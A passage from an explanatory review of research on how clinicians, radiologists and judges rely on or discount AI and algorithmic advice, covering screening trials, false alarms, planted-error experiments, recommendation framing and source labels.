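Under-reliance is harder to identify when experts choose what to ask an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. Physicians with access may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not measure which.

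Evidence of discounting also comes from live screening. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI each assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of them flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman for more tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results for mammograms that only one of the three had flagged.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
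|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% |

Radiologists recalled women about a third as often when only the AI had flagged the mammogram as when only one radiologist had. Yet these recalls found about 10 cancers per 1,000 mammograms flagged only by the AI (1,000 × 0.046 × 0.22), compared with about 5 per 1,000 flagged by only one radiologist. This suggests that the radiologists demanded stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flags, but it does not prove that they missed cancers as a result. They may have looked at each image and correctly picked out the few AI flags that deserved attention, in which case they recalled too many women flagged by a colleague. Only later diagnoses among the women they did not recall could settle this.

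### False alarms when the disease is rare

When few patients have a disease, even a fairly accurate AI produces mostly false alarms. Kim and colleagues give the example of an aneurysm detector with 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, in a population where 2% have an aneurysm. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag about 18 of the 20 who have one and 162 of the 980 who do not, so about nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

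*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI in their ordinary work to detect bleeding in the brain. Only 18.5% agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and many comments mentioned false alarms caused by harmless calcium deposits and image artefacts. About half (50.8%) trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading, but only two (3.1%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. A third said the time they spent on false alarms outweighed the AI's benefits. This view was more common among specialists in brain imaging (52.2%) than among the others (23.8%).

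Such doubts can be reasonable when most alerts are false. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hospitals across the United States had adopted, in which about 88% of alerts were false and the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors who discounted those alerts were right to do so. But discounting becomes under-reliance when an expert stops checking alerts that a quick look would confirm. The survey measured attitudes, so it cannot show whether this happened.

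False alarms can also make experts more cautious. In the same survey, 30.8% of radiologists said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and 32.3% felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said that, because of the legal risk, they would feel compelled to order follow-up after an AI alarm even if they doubted that the patient had an aneurysm.

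### Planted errors and everyday screening

Experiments with deliberate errors can show that experts are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how much harm such advice does in practice. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. In the eye-tracking study, the AI was wrong on 47% of cases (28 of 60). Real systems make fewer errors, but researchers need many to measure how people respond to them.

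The next table shows what overall accuracy would have been in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues if the AI had made fewer errors. The calculation assumes that the radiologists would respond to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment.

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Inexperienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in the experiment | 61.7% | 71.3% |
| 10% | 73.7% | 78.6% |
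| 2% | 78.5% | 81.6% |

If experts behave the same way as errors become rarer, following those errors does less harm overall, and the advantage of experience shrinks from almost 10 percentage points to 3. But their behaviour may change, because someone who meets an error in every fiftieth case may check less carefully than someone who meets one in every third. A high planted error rate therefore exaggerates the number of errors that experts would follow in practice, but it may understate how likely they are to follow each one.

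Simulated advice adds further uncertainty. A real AI tends to fail on particular kinds of image, such as scans with calcium deposits, which its users can learn to recognize. Researchers who assign errors by hand remove this clue. But a real AI may fail on images that people also find hard, whereas a planted error may fall on an easy one. The readings also had no consequences for patients, as Sánchez points out, so the radiologists may have taken less care than usual.

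The scoring method can also exaggerate the harm. Dratsch and colleagues counted a rating as correct only if it matched the exact BI-RADS category. Categories 1 and 2 are both benign, so a radiologist who moves from one to the other is marked wrong even though the patient's treatment may not change. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee doctors, instead counted an answer as correct if it fell in the right group: benign (1 and 2), intermediate (3) or malignant (4 and 5). A fall from 80% to 20% in exact matches could correspond to a much smaller fall in correct clinical decisions.

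A test set with extra cancers can still show a benefit from AI when researchers do not also add extra AI errors. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports an experiment with a commercial AI and 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better with the AI than without it.

The best evidence from everyday practice comes from a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its full results. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them.

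| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after screening has failed to find them. If radiologists had overlooked many more cancers because the AI did not mark them, the rate of interval cancers should have risen. It was 12% lower with the AI, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's standard that AI-supported screening should be no more than 20% worse. Specificity was equal in both groups, which shows that the AI's false alarms did not cause a net increase in unnecessary recalls. According to Sánchez, the reading workload was also 44% lower in the AI group.

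Gommers and colleagues measured the combined effect of having AI sort and mark the mammograms and radiologists interpret them. Unlike the experiments with planted errors, their trial did not measure how often radiologists accepted wrong advice. About eight in every 1,000 women in the AI group had a cancer that doctors found at screening or in the interval afterwards. If an AI missed one cancer in ten, a radiologist would meet such a miss in fewer than one woman in 1,000, compared with 14 of the 60 cases in the eye-tracking study. Radiologists could therefore detect far fewer of the cancers the AI missed, and the programme could still find more cancers overall.

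*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a study with similar results from Korea's national screening programme, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram. AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, without a significant change in recalls. In breast screening, the benefits of a good AI have so far outweighed the harm from over-relying on it. This does not carry over to systems that make more errors or to tasks where experts cannot check the advice by looking again at an image.

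### Experience, skill, self-confidence and the AI's record

Experience is the best-supported explanation of which experts follow wrong advice. In both the mammography and the aneurysm experiments, the most experienced radiologists resisted it best. The evidence is limited, since the two most experienced groups had only eight members in total.

Experience poorly predicts who benefits from AI overall. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 of the radiologists from Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI assistance reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would gain. When the researchers combined all three to make a prediction,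 the radiologists expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and those expected to gain less improved by 0.09.

These results are compatible with the experiments on wrong advice. Inexperienced experts may gain more from right advice and lose more from wrong advice, as the least experienced radiologists in the aneurysm experiment seem to have done. If these effects are similar in size, experience will not predict the net benefit. The results may also differ because experience matters most at the start of a career. The inexperienced radiologists in the aneurysm study had at most a year of neuroradiology, while half the radiologists in the chest X-ray study had more than six years of experience.

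Radiologists' skill, which Yu and colleagues measured by each radiologist's error without AI, did not reliably predict benefit either. A common statistical mistake can make AI appear to help the weakest experts most. Suppose a radiologist happens to misjudge a scan when reading it alone. Their next reading will probably be better, with or without AI. A researcher who uses the same scans to measure both skill and improvement will attribute this improvement to the AI. When Yu and colleagues made this mistake on purpose, each extra point of unaided error seemed to add about 0.36 points of benefit. When they measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

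Skilled radiologists were still more accurate than their less skilled colleagues after both received AI advice. A review, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, similarly found that senior doctors using AI outperformed junior doctors using it, after adjusting for the type of scan. Skill would produce such differences in final accuracy even if the AI helped everyone equally.

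Most evidence on self-confidence comes from people working outside their profession. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 participants, in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. This could explain why experts under-rely on AI, but radiologists in the aneurysm study were sometimes swayed by wrong advice even where they had been confident. Most of the ratings that rose with a false alarm were for arteries that the same radiologist had called certainly normal when reading alone weeks earlier.

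The AI's record of errors plausibly affects how much experts defer to it, but there is little direct evidence of this. In the brain-bleed survey, frequent false alarms were linked with distrust, but there was no comparison group using a more reliable AI. The mammography and aneurysm experiments both began by showing radiologists examples where the AI was right, which may have made them defer more, but neither included a group that saw the AI's mistakes first. In the prostate study, giving radiologists precise figures on the AI's past accuracy barely changed how often they agreed with it.

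The accuracy of the AI's advice on a given case matters more than any of these characteristics. Yu and colleagues found that advice within 20 points of the correct probability reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average, while advice more than 80 points off increased it by 16.8. Only 371 assessments involved advice that inaccurate, compared with 176,130 in the most accurate group. For errors of the same size, probabilities that were too high did more harm than those that were too low. The researchers caution that other differences between the cases may contribute to this pattern. Since neither experience nor skill predicted who would benefit, they recommend testing each radiologist with and without the AI, on patients like those the radiologist will see.

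## Does the wording of a recommendation change what experts decide?

An AI that detects a risk of violence can report the risk or recommend an action, such as calling the police. Recommending an action has more influence than reporting the risk, both in an experiment with clinicians and in real decisions by bail judges. Changing how a risk is expressed, for instance from "20%" to "20 out of 100", has had less consistent effects. It changed the decisions of some forensic clinicians in surveys from around 2000, but not those of court professionals in later studies.

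### Instructions and flags in emergency calls

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested 516 non-experts and 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each one, they chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

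One group of participants decided without AI, and the others saw advice from one of two language models. The biased model was much more likely to suggest calling the police if the man was African-American or Muslim, while the unbiased model was equally likely to suggest it whatever his race or religion. The researchers made the biased model by training GPT-2, an early language model, on only 2,000 short example sentences.

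The advice also came in two styles. Some participants read an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", while others read a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model favoured medical help, the first group read a recommendation to send it, and the second group saw no flag.

The table gives the results as odds ratios. A figure above 1 in the column for African-American men means that participants called the police more often for them than for Caucasian men. In the column for Muslim men, the comparison is with men whose religion the summary did not mention. In the last column, a figure above 1 means that participants called the police more often when the AI suggested it. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

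| Participants and advice | Number | African-American men | Muslim men | AI suggests police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, no AI | 102 | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Clinicians, instruction, unbiased AI | 87 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74* |
| Clinicians, instruction, biased AI | 90 | 1.54* | 1.49* | 2.82* |
| Clinicians, flag, unbiased AI | 80 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57* |
| Clinicians, flag, biased AI | 79 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
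| Non-experts, no AI | 108 | 1.10 | 0.73 | – |
| Non-experts, instruction, unbiased AI | 114 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 2.87* |
| Non-experts, instruction, biased AI | 103 | 1.55* | 1.72* | 3.82* |
| Non-experts, flag, unbiased AI | 94 | 1.14 | 0.78 | 1.18 |
| Non-experts, flag, biased AI | 97 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts treated the men significantly differently by race or religion. Instructions from the biased model led both groups to call the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, but flags from the same model did not. Clinical training did not significantly reduce the effect of the biased instructions, although the clinicians were not dispatchers and so were not fully expert in the task. Adam and colleagues compare the decision to call the police to decisions clinicians do face, such as whether to use restraints or call hospital guards.

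The evidence that flags influenced clinicians less than instructions did is stronger than the evidence that flags prevented racial disparities. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the gap in how far clinicians followed the biased model (2.82 with instructions, 0.87 with flags) is unlikely to be due to chance, and so is the gap in their treatment of Muslim men (1.49 and 0.79). But the gap for African-American men (1.54 and 1.12) is small enough that it could be due to chance.

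### Why a flag has less influence

Adam and colleagues suggest that flags left participants enough leeway to correct the model's mistakes. A clinician who sees a flag must still use the details of the call to decide whether the risk justifies contacting the police. An instruction supplies the answer, so it is easier to accept without checking.

The two messages may also have meant different things to participants. The model's output was the same, and the instructions linked the police to violence, so the flag and the recommendation pointed to the same choice. But "risk of violence" could describe a small risk, while "you should call for police help" implies that the risk is large enough to act on. Participants who gave the flag less weight may have been responding sensibly to a weaker statement. A missing flag is also less noticeable than an explicit recommendation to send medical help. The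 difference in responses is therefore close to a strict framing effect, but the two messages did not convey identical information.

Flags also seem to weaken good advice. Among non-experts, the odds ratio for following the unbiased model fell from 2.87 with instructions to 1.18 with flags, which was no longer significant. Among clinicians it also fell, from 2.74 to 1.57, though this drop could be due to chance. If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, an odds ratio of 2.74 raises this to 54%, and one of 1.57 raises it to 40%.

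The clinicians still followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent but not the biased model's, which looks like appropriate reliance. Adam and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that clinicians may have found the biased model unreasonable because it suggested calling the police more often. They also analysed how participants treated different groups of men, not whether each call to the police was justified. An unbiased model can still be wrong, so the results do not show whether flags made decisions more accurate. That probably depends on whether the AI or the expert is more accurate, as with any display that reduces an AI's influence.

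A flag that doesn't change clinicians' judgement also doesn't correct any prejudice they already have. The summaries mentioned race and religion openly, for example by describing a man as a practising Muslim. A name, an accent or a photograph might have triggered unconscious bias that these descriptions did not. Adam likewise said in MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* that the result "doesn't mean that humans are not biased". If clinicians are already biased, an unbiased instruction could do more to correct them than an unbiased flag.

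### Recommendations to bail judges

A policy change in Kentucky made it possible to test explicit recommendations in real cases. After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the conditions for release, which often include a payment known as money bail. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976. By 2011, judges could see whether a defendant was rated at low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being arrested again. In June of that year, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, while the method for calculating risk stayed the same.

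Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared decisions before and after the policy. Judges could have become more lenient in 2011 for other reasons, so Albright compared the change for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who received no lenient recommendation. Relative to the high-risk group, decisions not to set money bail rose by 50%. The rise was about 40% among defendants with scores near the line between moderate and high risk, who were very similar to each other.

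These figures may overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk rating, which some may have ignored before. To estimate how often judges had already used the rating, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation does not. The size of the jump in judges' decisions at this line suggested that they had used it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright concluded that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

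A second check covered defendants charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. Judges would have learned little from a low-risk rating in these cases, but the share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

The judges received the same predictions of what defendants would do before and after the policy, but the recommendations added a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Two jurisdictions could attach opposite recommendations to the same score. Because the recommendations added this judgement, the Kentucky result is a presentation effect but not a framing effect in the strict sense. Kentucky's score was also much simpler than a modern AI system.

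Albright argues that the recommendation changed judges' incentives more than their beliefs. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge normally takes the blame. If the judge followed an official recommendation, the people who designed it can share the blame. Judges may also have read the policy as telling them what the state expected, which would produce a similar pattern.

Decisions in the hotline experiment had no consequences, so liability cannot explain its result. Instructions may therefore influence experts in two ways, by sparing them from working out what action a risk calls for and by protecting them if the action goes wrong. The second applies only when decisions have real consequences. In *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making*, a survey using fictional cases, structured guidelines did not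 change how likely 146 professionals were to release a defendant without bail. This is consistent with the liability explanation, but only about 12 of the professionals (8.3%) were judges. The guidelines also added information, so the survey did not test wording alone.

Recommendations can change legal decisions, even when they are mistaken. Albright describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines. Officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentences, and recommendations that were too high or too low still affected the sentences judges imposed. Hausman found that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement released 50% fewer people after it removed release recommendations from its software. The agency changed the software's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

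### Flags and scores in breast screening

A flag on a mammogram can also contain a hidden recommendation. Many screening systems score each image and flag those above a threshold. The flag doesn't show whether the score was just above the threshold or near the maximum, but the threshold reflects a decision about how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows how such a threshold can influence radiologists. Three radiologists assessed mammograms from 758 women, half of whom received a cancer diagnosis within two years, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 40 for a flag. This threshold was chosen in an earlier study so that the AI's specificity would match that of an average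 radiologist in ordinary screening.

| | Radiologists without AI | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Specificity | 67% | 86% | 96% |

With the AI, the radiologists' balance between missed cancers and false alarms moved closer to the AI's. Two readers assessed each mammogram, with two of the radiologists sharing the role of first reader. The first reader changed 66 mammograms from suspicious to normal and only 2 the other way, while the second reader changed 102 to normal and 4 to suspicious. Most of the mammograms changed to normal came from healthy women, but 25 of the first reader's and 32 of the second reader's came from women with cancer.

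The radiologists changed their minds mainly when they had been unsure. The first reader cleared 30% and the second reader 48% of the mammograms they had placed in the middle of a five-point scale of suspicion, but they cleared hardly any they had rated as more suspicious. They rarely deferred to the AI on tiny calcium deposits, a relatively clear sign, but did so more often on distorted tissue, which is subtler.

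A threshold that suits ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer, is too strict for a group in which half do, because by Bayes' rule the same score means a higher chance of cancer in that group. The radiologists did not know the proportion of cancers, and the flag gave them no reason to adjust for it. But they saw both the score and the flag, so the study cannot show whether the score alone would have influenced them less. Showing one group of radiologists only the scores and another only the flags would test this directly.

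### Benefits, costs and chances of success

Cabitza (2027), in *How Explanation Framing Shapes Reliance on AI in Clinical Decision Support*, tested the wording of AI explanations with 52 obstetric nurses and 15 clinical scenarios. Some explanations stressed the benefits of following the advice, others stressed downsides such as the risks of not following it, and others were neutral. The nurses made more accurate diagnoses with either kind of emphasis than with neutral explanations.

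Stressing the costs of ignoring advice had the strongest effect on reliance, greatly increasing appropriate reliance but often also increasing automation bias. Cabitza contrasts automation bias with self-anchoring bias, in which people dismiss correct advice because they are too confident in their first judgement. A warning about costs could reduce self-anchoring by giving a nurse a reason to reconsider. But it gives the same reason when the advice is wrong, and Cabitza concludes that strategic framing can improve performance only if the AI is reliable.

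Neutral explanations omit the consequences that the others mention, so comparing them with the others does not strictly test framing. The benefit and cost versions are equivalent only if they describe the same outcome in different words. "Acting now protects the baby" and "ignoring this advice could lead to injury" are not equivalent, because they make claims about different choices. The experiment was also small, with 52 nurses, and other professionals may respond differently.

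Risk estimates about people allow a stricter test because the same estimate can be worded in two ways. A 30% chance that someone will become violent is also a 70% chance that they will not. Scurich and John (2011), in *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, studied the framing of statistical risk estimates in decisions about whether to send a person to a psychiatric hospital against their will. *Pretrial risk assessment, release recommendations, and racial bias* (2023) tested the same kind of framing on 246 people who work in pretrial courts. The participants read about a person facing charges and recommended release with or without conditions. Some read the person's chance of success before trial, and others read the chance of failure.

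The wording of the risk estimate made no significant difference to the court professionals' recommendations. In the study by McNeil and colleagues, by contrast, physicians' choices depended on whether they read survival or mortality figures. One reason may be that the court professionals made little use of the estimate, so its wording had little chance to influence them. They were more likely to attach conditions to a high-risk release than to a low-risk one when the person was White, but not when the person was Black. The experiment is good evidence against a large framing effect in this setting, but not against framing effects on experts who rely heavily on a score.

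### "20 out of 100" and "20%"

The survey in which forensic clinicians reacted more strongly to "20 out of 100 patients" than to "20% likely" also tested how the format affected clinicians' own estimates. Slovic and colleagues asked these psychologists and psychiatrists to read summaries of real psychiatric patients and judge how likely each was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. Clinicians who answered with a frequency gave lower estimates on average than those who answered with a probability, but for any given estimate, they considered the patient more dangerous.

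The format could therefore affect a decision twice. An expert who states a risk as a frequency may give a lower number, and a colleague who reads that number may find it more alarming than the equivalent percentage. An AI's estimate does not depend on its format, so only the effect on the reader would apply to an AI's risk score.

Slovic and colleagues thought that frequencies produced more frightening images than percentages. A reader can picture twenty violent patients from "20 out of 100", while "20% likely" is more abstract. The two statements contain the same information if the 100 patients resemble the one under discussion, so the difference is framing in the strict sense.

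The clinicians also judged patients less likely to cause harm when the answer scale let them distinguish more finely between small probabilities. Neither switching to frequencies nor training in how to make such judgements removed this effect. Seeing 1%, 2% and 5% offered as answers may lead people to think that low answers are normal.

Monahan and colleagues surveyed 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work to test whether frequencies make people more cautious by bringing vivid images to mind. If so, a vivid description of the violence should have the same effect. Frequencies and vivid descriptions both led to more cautious decisions, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. These psychologists may have found violence easier to imagine, or may have worried more about the consequences of releasing someone dangerous. The vivid descriptions could also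 have conveyed more detail about what might happen, so only the comparison between frequencies and percentages kept the information identical.

Both surveys predate modern AI tools. The later experiment with 246 pretrial professionals also compared probabilities with frequencies, but found no significant difference in recommendations. This may be because people in court respond less to such images than forensic clinicians do, or because choosing conditions for release differs from deciding whether to keep a patient in hospital. It is too early to assume that an AI's risk score will cause more alarm when given as a frequency, especially outside forensic psychiatry.

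### Risk categories in court

Courts often receive risk as a category such as "high", without a number. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, which describes an updated tool for predicting violence, warns that categories can hide differences in risk and reduce precision. If "high" covers everything above 30%, a person at 31% gets the same label as one at 80%. The label also adds somebody's opinion that 31% should count as high.

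*Judicial decision making in involuntary civil commitments*, a University of Alabama study, tested how 403 US judges respond to such labels. Each judge read one of ten versions of a case about whether to commit someone to hospital. Some versions gave the risk of violence as a category, a probability or a frequency. Others described the person's risk without predicting violence, or focused on managing the risk.

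Of the three kinds of prediction, the judges considered categories the most useful evidence, but their rulings were no stricter after a category than after a probability or a frequency. Predictions in general led to stricter rulings than the descriptions or management advice did. Judges' legal philosophy and their fear of wrongly releasing someone dangerous also affected how strict they were. The study had only about 40 judges for each version of the case, and 18% of those invited took part, so it could have missed a modest effect of format.

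Ratings of risk may be easier to change than rulings. In *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?* (Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues, 2019), 103 former jurors read an expert's testimony and rated a defendant's risk of violence. Those given numbers rated the risk lower than those given a category or a plan for managing it. Jurors overestimated the risk with every format. The expert put it at 17% over seven years and 31% over ten, while the jurors' estimates ranged from about 40% to 62%. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, which summarizes another 2019 study of jurors, advises experts to combine several formats to prevent such overestimates. Judges who see risk assessments regularly may interpret them differently from jurors, who are laypeople.

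*Risk Perception and Risk Communication* (2025) gave 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers a fictional case with a risk estimate shown as either a single percentage (30%, 40% or 50%) or a range ("30%–50%"). Rodriguez, who describes the same experiment, explains that a single figure may overstate how certain the estimate is. The range gave participants extra information, but it did not change their decisions.

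The participants either interpreted the risk estimate subjectively or created their own criteria for risk. Neither a percentage nor a range indicated how much risk was too much. An explicit recommendation does, which may be why the one in Kentucky strongly affected bail decisions, while changing how risk is expressed has had little effect on court professionals.

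## Does it matter who the advice is said to come from and how good it is said to be?

Telling experts where advice comes from affects their opinion of it more reliably than it affects their decisions. Radiologists have rated advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, but followed it about as often as the same advice attributed to a colleague. Claims about a system's accuracy have a similar effect. Family doctors who read a favourable account of a cancer risk algorithm liked it more, but there was no clear sign that they gave its estimates more weight.

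### The same advice from an AI or a radiologist

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. The second group often reads such images but has less training in doing so. Each case came with findings and a suggested diagnosis, all prepared by human experts. Some participants read that the advice came from "CHEST-AI", a well-trained AI model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both were described as having a performance record "on par with experts in the field". Each participant received six right suggestions and two wrong ones.

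The content of the advice and its claimed performance were identical, so changing the label comes close to framing in the strict sense. The label still carries some information, though, because a physician could reasonably expect an AI and a colleague to make different mistakes.

Participants rated the advice on seven-point scales for agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the source again. They then accepted the suggested diagnosis or replaced it with their own.

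| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of "human" advice compared with "AI" advice | 0.53 points higher | 0.22 points higher (not significant) |
| Effect of the label on diagnostic accuracy | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gain in accuracy when advice was right instead of wrong | 40 percentage points | 38 percentage points |
| Accepted both wrong suggestions | 27.5% | 41.7% |
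| Rejected both wrong suggestions | 28.3% | 17.3% |

The last two rows imply that radiologists accepted about half of the wrong advice, and the other physicians about 62% of it. Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong suggestion as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician's alternative was also wrong. Their accuracy score therefore measures whether physicians followed right advice and rejected wrong advice.

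Radiologists had a lower opinion of the AI but were not noticeably less likely to follow it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists really thought. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect on behaviour, especially among the non-radiologists, for whom the label's effect on accuracy came close to statistical significance.

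### When all the advice is right

Two years later, many of the same researchers used the same X-rays with 223 other physicians in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, the experiment with annotated images described earlier. This time, all the advice was correct. Non-radiologists rated advice 0.24 points higher when it came with annotations, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. The label itself changed average ratings by 0.04 points or less among both radiologists and non-radiologists. This difference was not significant, although the paper's abstract states that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice.

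The label may have affected behaviour in this experiment, since accuracy across all participants was significantly higher when the advice was labelled as coming from AI. The gain was about 4 percentage points for non-radiologists and 3 for radiologists, but neither was significant on its own. Every suggestion was correct, so the AI label may simply have made physicians more willing to agree, which would have lowered their accuracy if the advice had been wrong.

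Radiologists were also more confident in their diagnoses when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that radiologists expected an AI to examine images differently from a human, and so took its agreement as stronger confirmation. That would be sensible if the AI's errors were unrelated to their own, but the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues tended to overestimate how independent the two were. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert* found that the AI label also slightly raised confidence outside medicine, when participants assessed sports events.

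The two X-ray experiments may have produced different ratings because only the participants in 2021 saw the adviser make mistakes. For correct advice without annotations, the average rating of the "AI" rose from 4.96 in 2021 to 5.28 in the follow-up, while the rating of the "radiologist" stayed almost the same (5.28 and 5.26). This fits other research in which people were less forgiving of errors made by an algorithm. The comparison is weaker evidence than a single experiment would give, because the two groups of physicians took part at different times.

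### Opinions of advice in other fields

A similar gap between opinion and behaviour appeared in an experiment by Howard and colleagues, in which people judged whether photographs of faces showed the same person. Participants trusted their own judgement most, an AI's second and other people's least, but the supposed source of the advice did not affect how well they did (described in Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*).

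*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment that did not involve professionals, attributed health advice to a human nurse, an AI nurse or the chatbot ChatGPT. The label explained about 3% of the variation in how credible participants found the advice and 1% in whether they thought a person in a story should take it.

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists judged psychological advice without being told who wrote it. They could not tell AI advice from expert advice, and on average they preferred the AI's. Yet 93.55% preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written. That belief may not have caused their preference, because they may have assumed that the advice they liked best was an expert's. Gaube and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning source labels at random.

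### Doses suggested by an AI and doses chosen by peers

Unlike diagnoses, many treatment decisions have no agreed right answer. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied one such decision, how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with a chart of the doses other doctors had given similar patients, some with an AI's suggested doses, and some with the AI's doses and a list of the patient features behind them.

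The researchers measured influence by comparing the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient with and without the added information. The table gives the average difference in either direction, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Information added | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Doses given by peers | 70 | 0.04 |
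| AI's doses | 90* | 0.05* |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85* | 0.05* |

Unlike the weight of advice, this measure doesn't adjust for how far the advice was from the doctors' own judgement. A large difference could mean that doctors gave the advice great weight, or that it was far from what they would have done anyway. Ordinary variation between doctors also increases the difference.

The result does not show that doctors prefer an AI to their peers. The peer doses were real, so they differed from the AI's, and doctors saw them as a spread of values instead of a single number, which is easier to copy whatever its source. The differences in dose were also fairly similar, so a significant result for the AI and a non-significant one for peers does not establish that the two had different effects.

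The experiment gives better evidence of the gap between what doctors say about AI and how they respond to its advice. Afterwards, doctors rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to use such a system for sepsis. Senior doctors averaged 2.16 and the others 2.55, although the AI's suggestions had just affected their prescriptions. Doctors' attitudes towards AI before the experiment did not significantly predict how close their doses were to the AI's, and explained less than 1% of the variation. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict it either.

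### Attempts to change attitudes

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tried to change radiologists' attitudes to AI directly. Before reading 15 mammograms, each radiologist watched a video about the potential of medical AI, its pitfalls or both, or watched no video. Authorities on medical AI and imaging presented the arguments. Senior radiologists had helped prepare the cases and the supposed AI output, in which 8 of 30 suggestions were wrong.

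The videos made no significant difference to the radiologists' errors. Across the whole study, which also tested explanations, radiologists gave the correct rating 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The researchers think general messages about AI mattered less than the images and suggestions in front of the radiologists.

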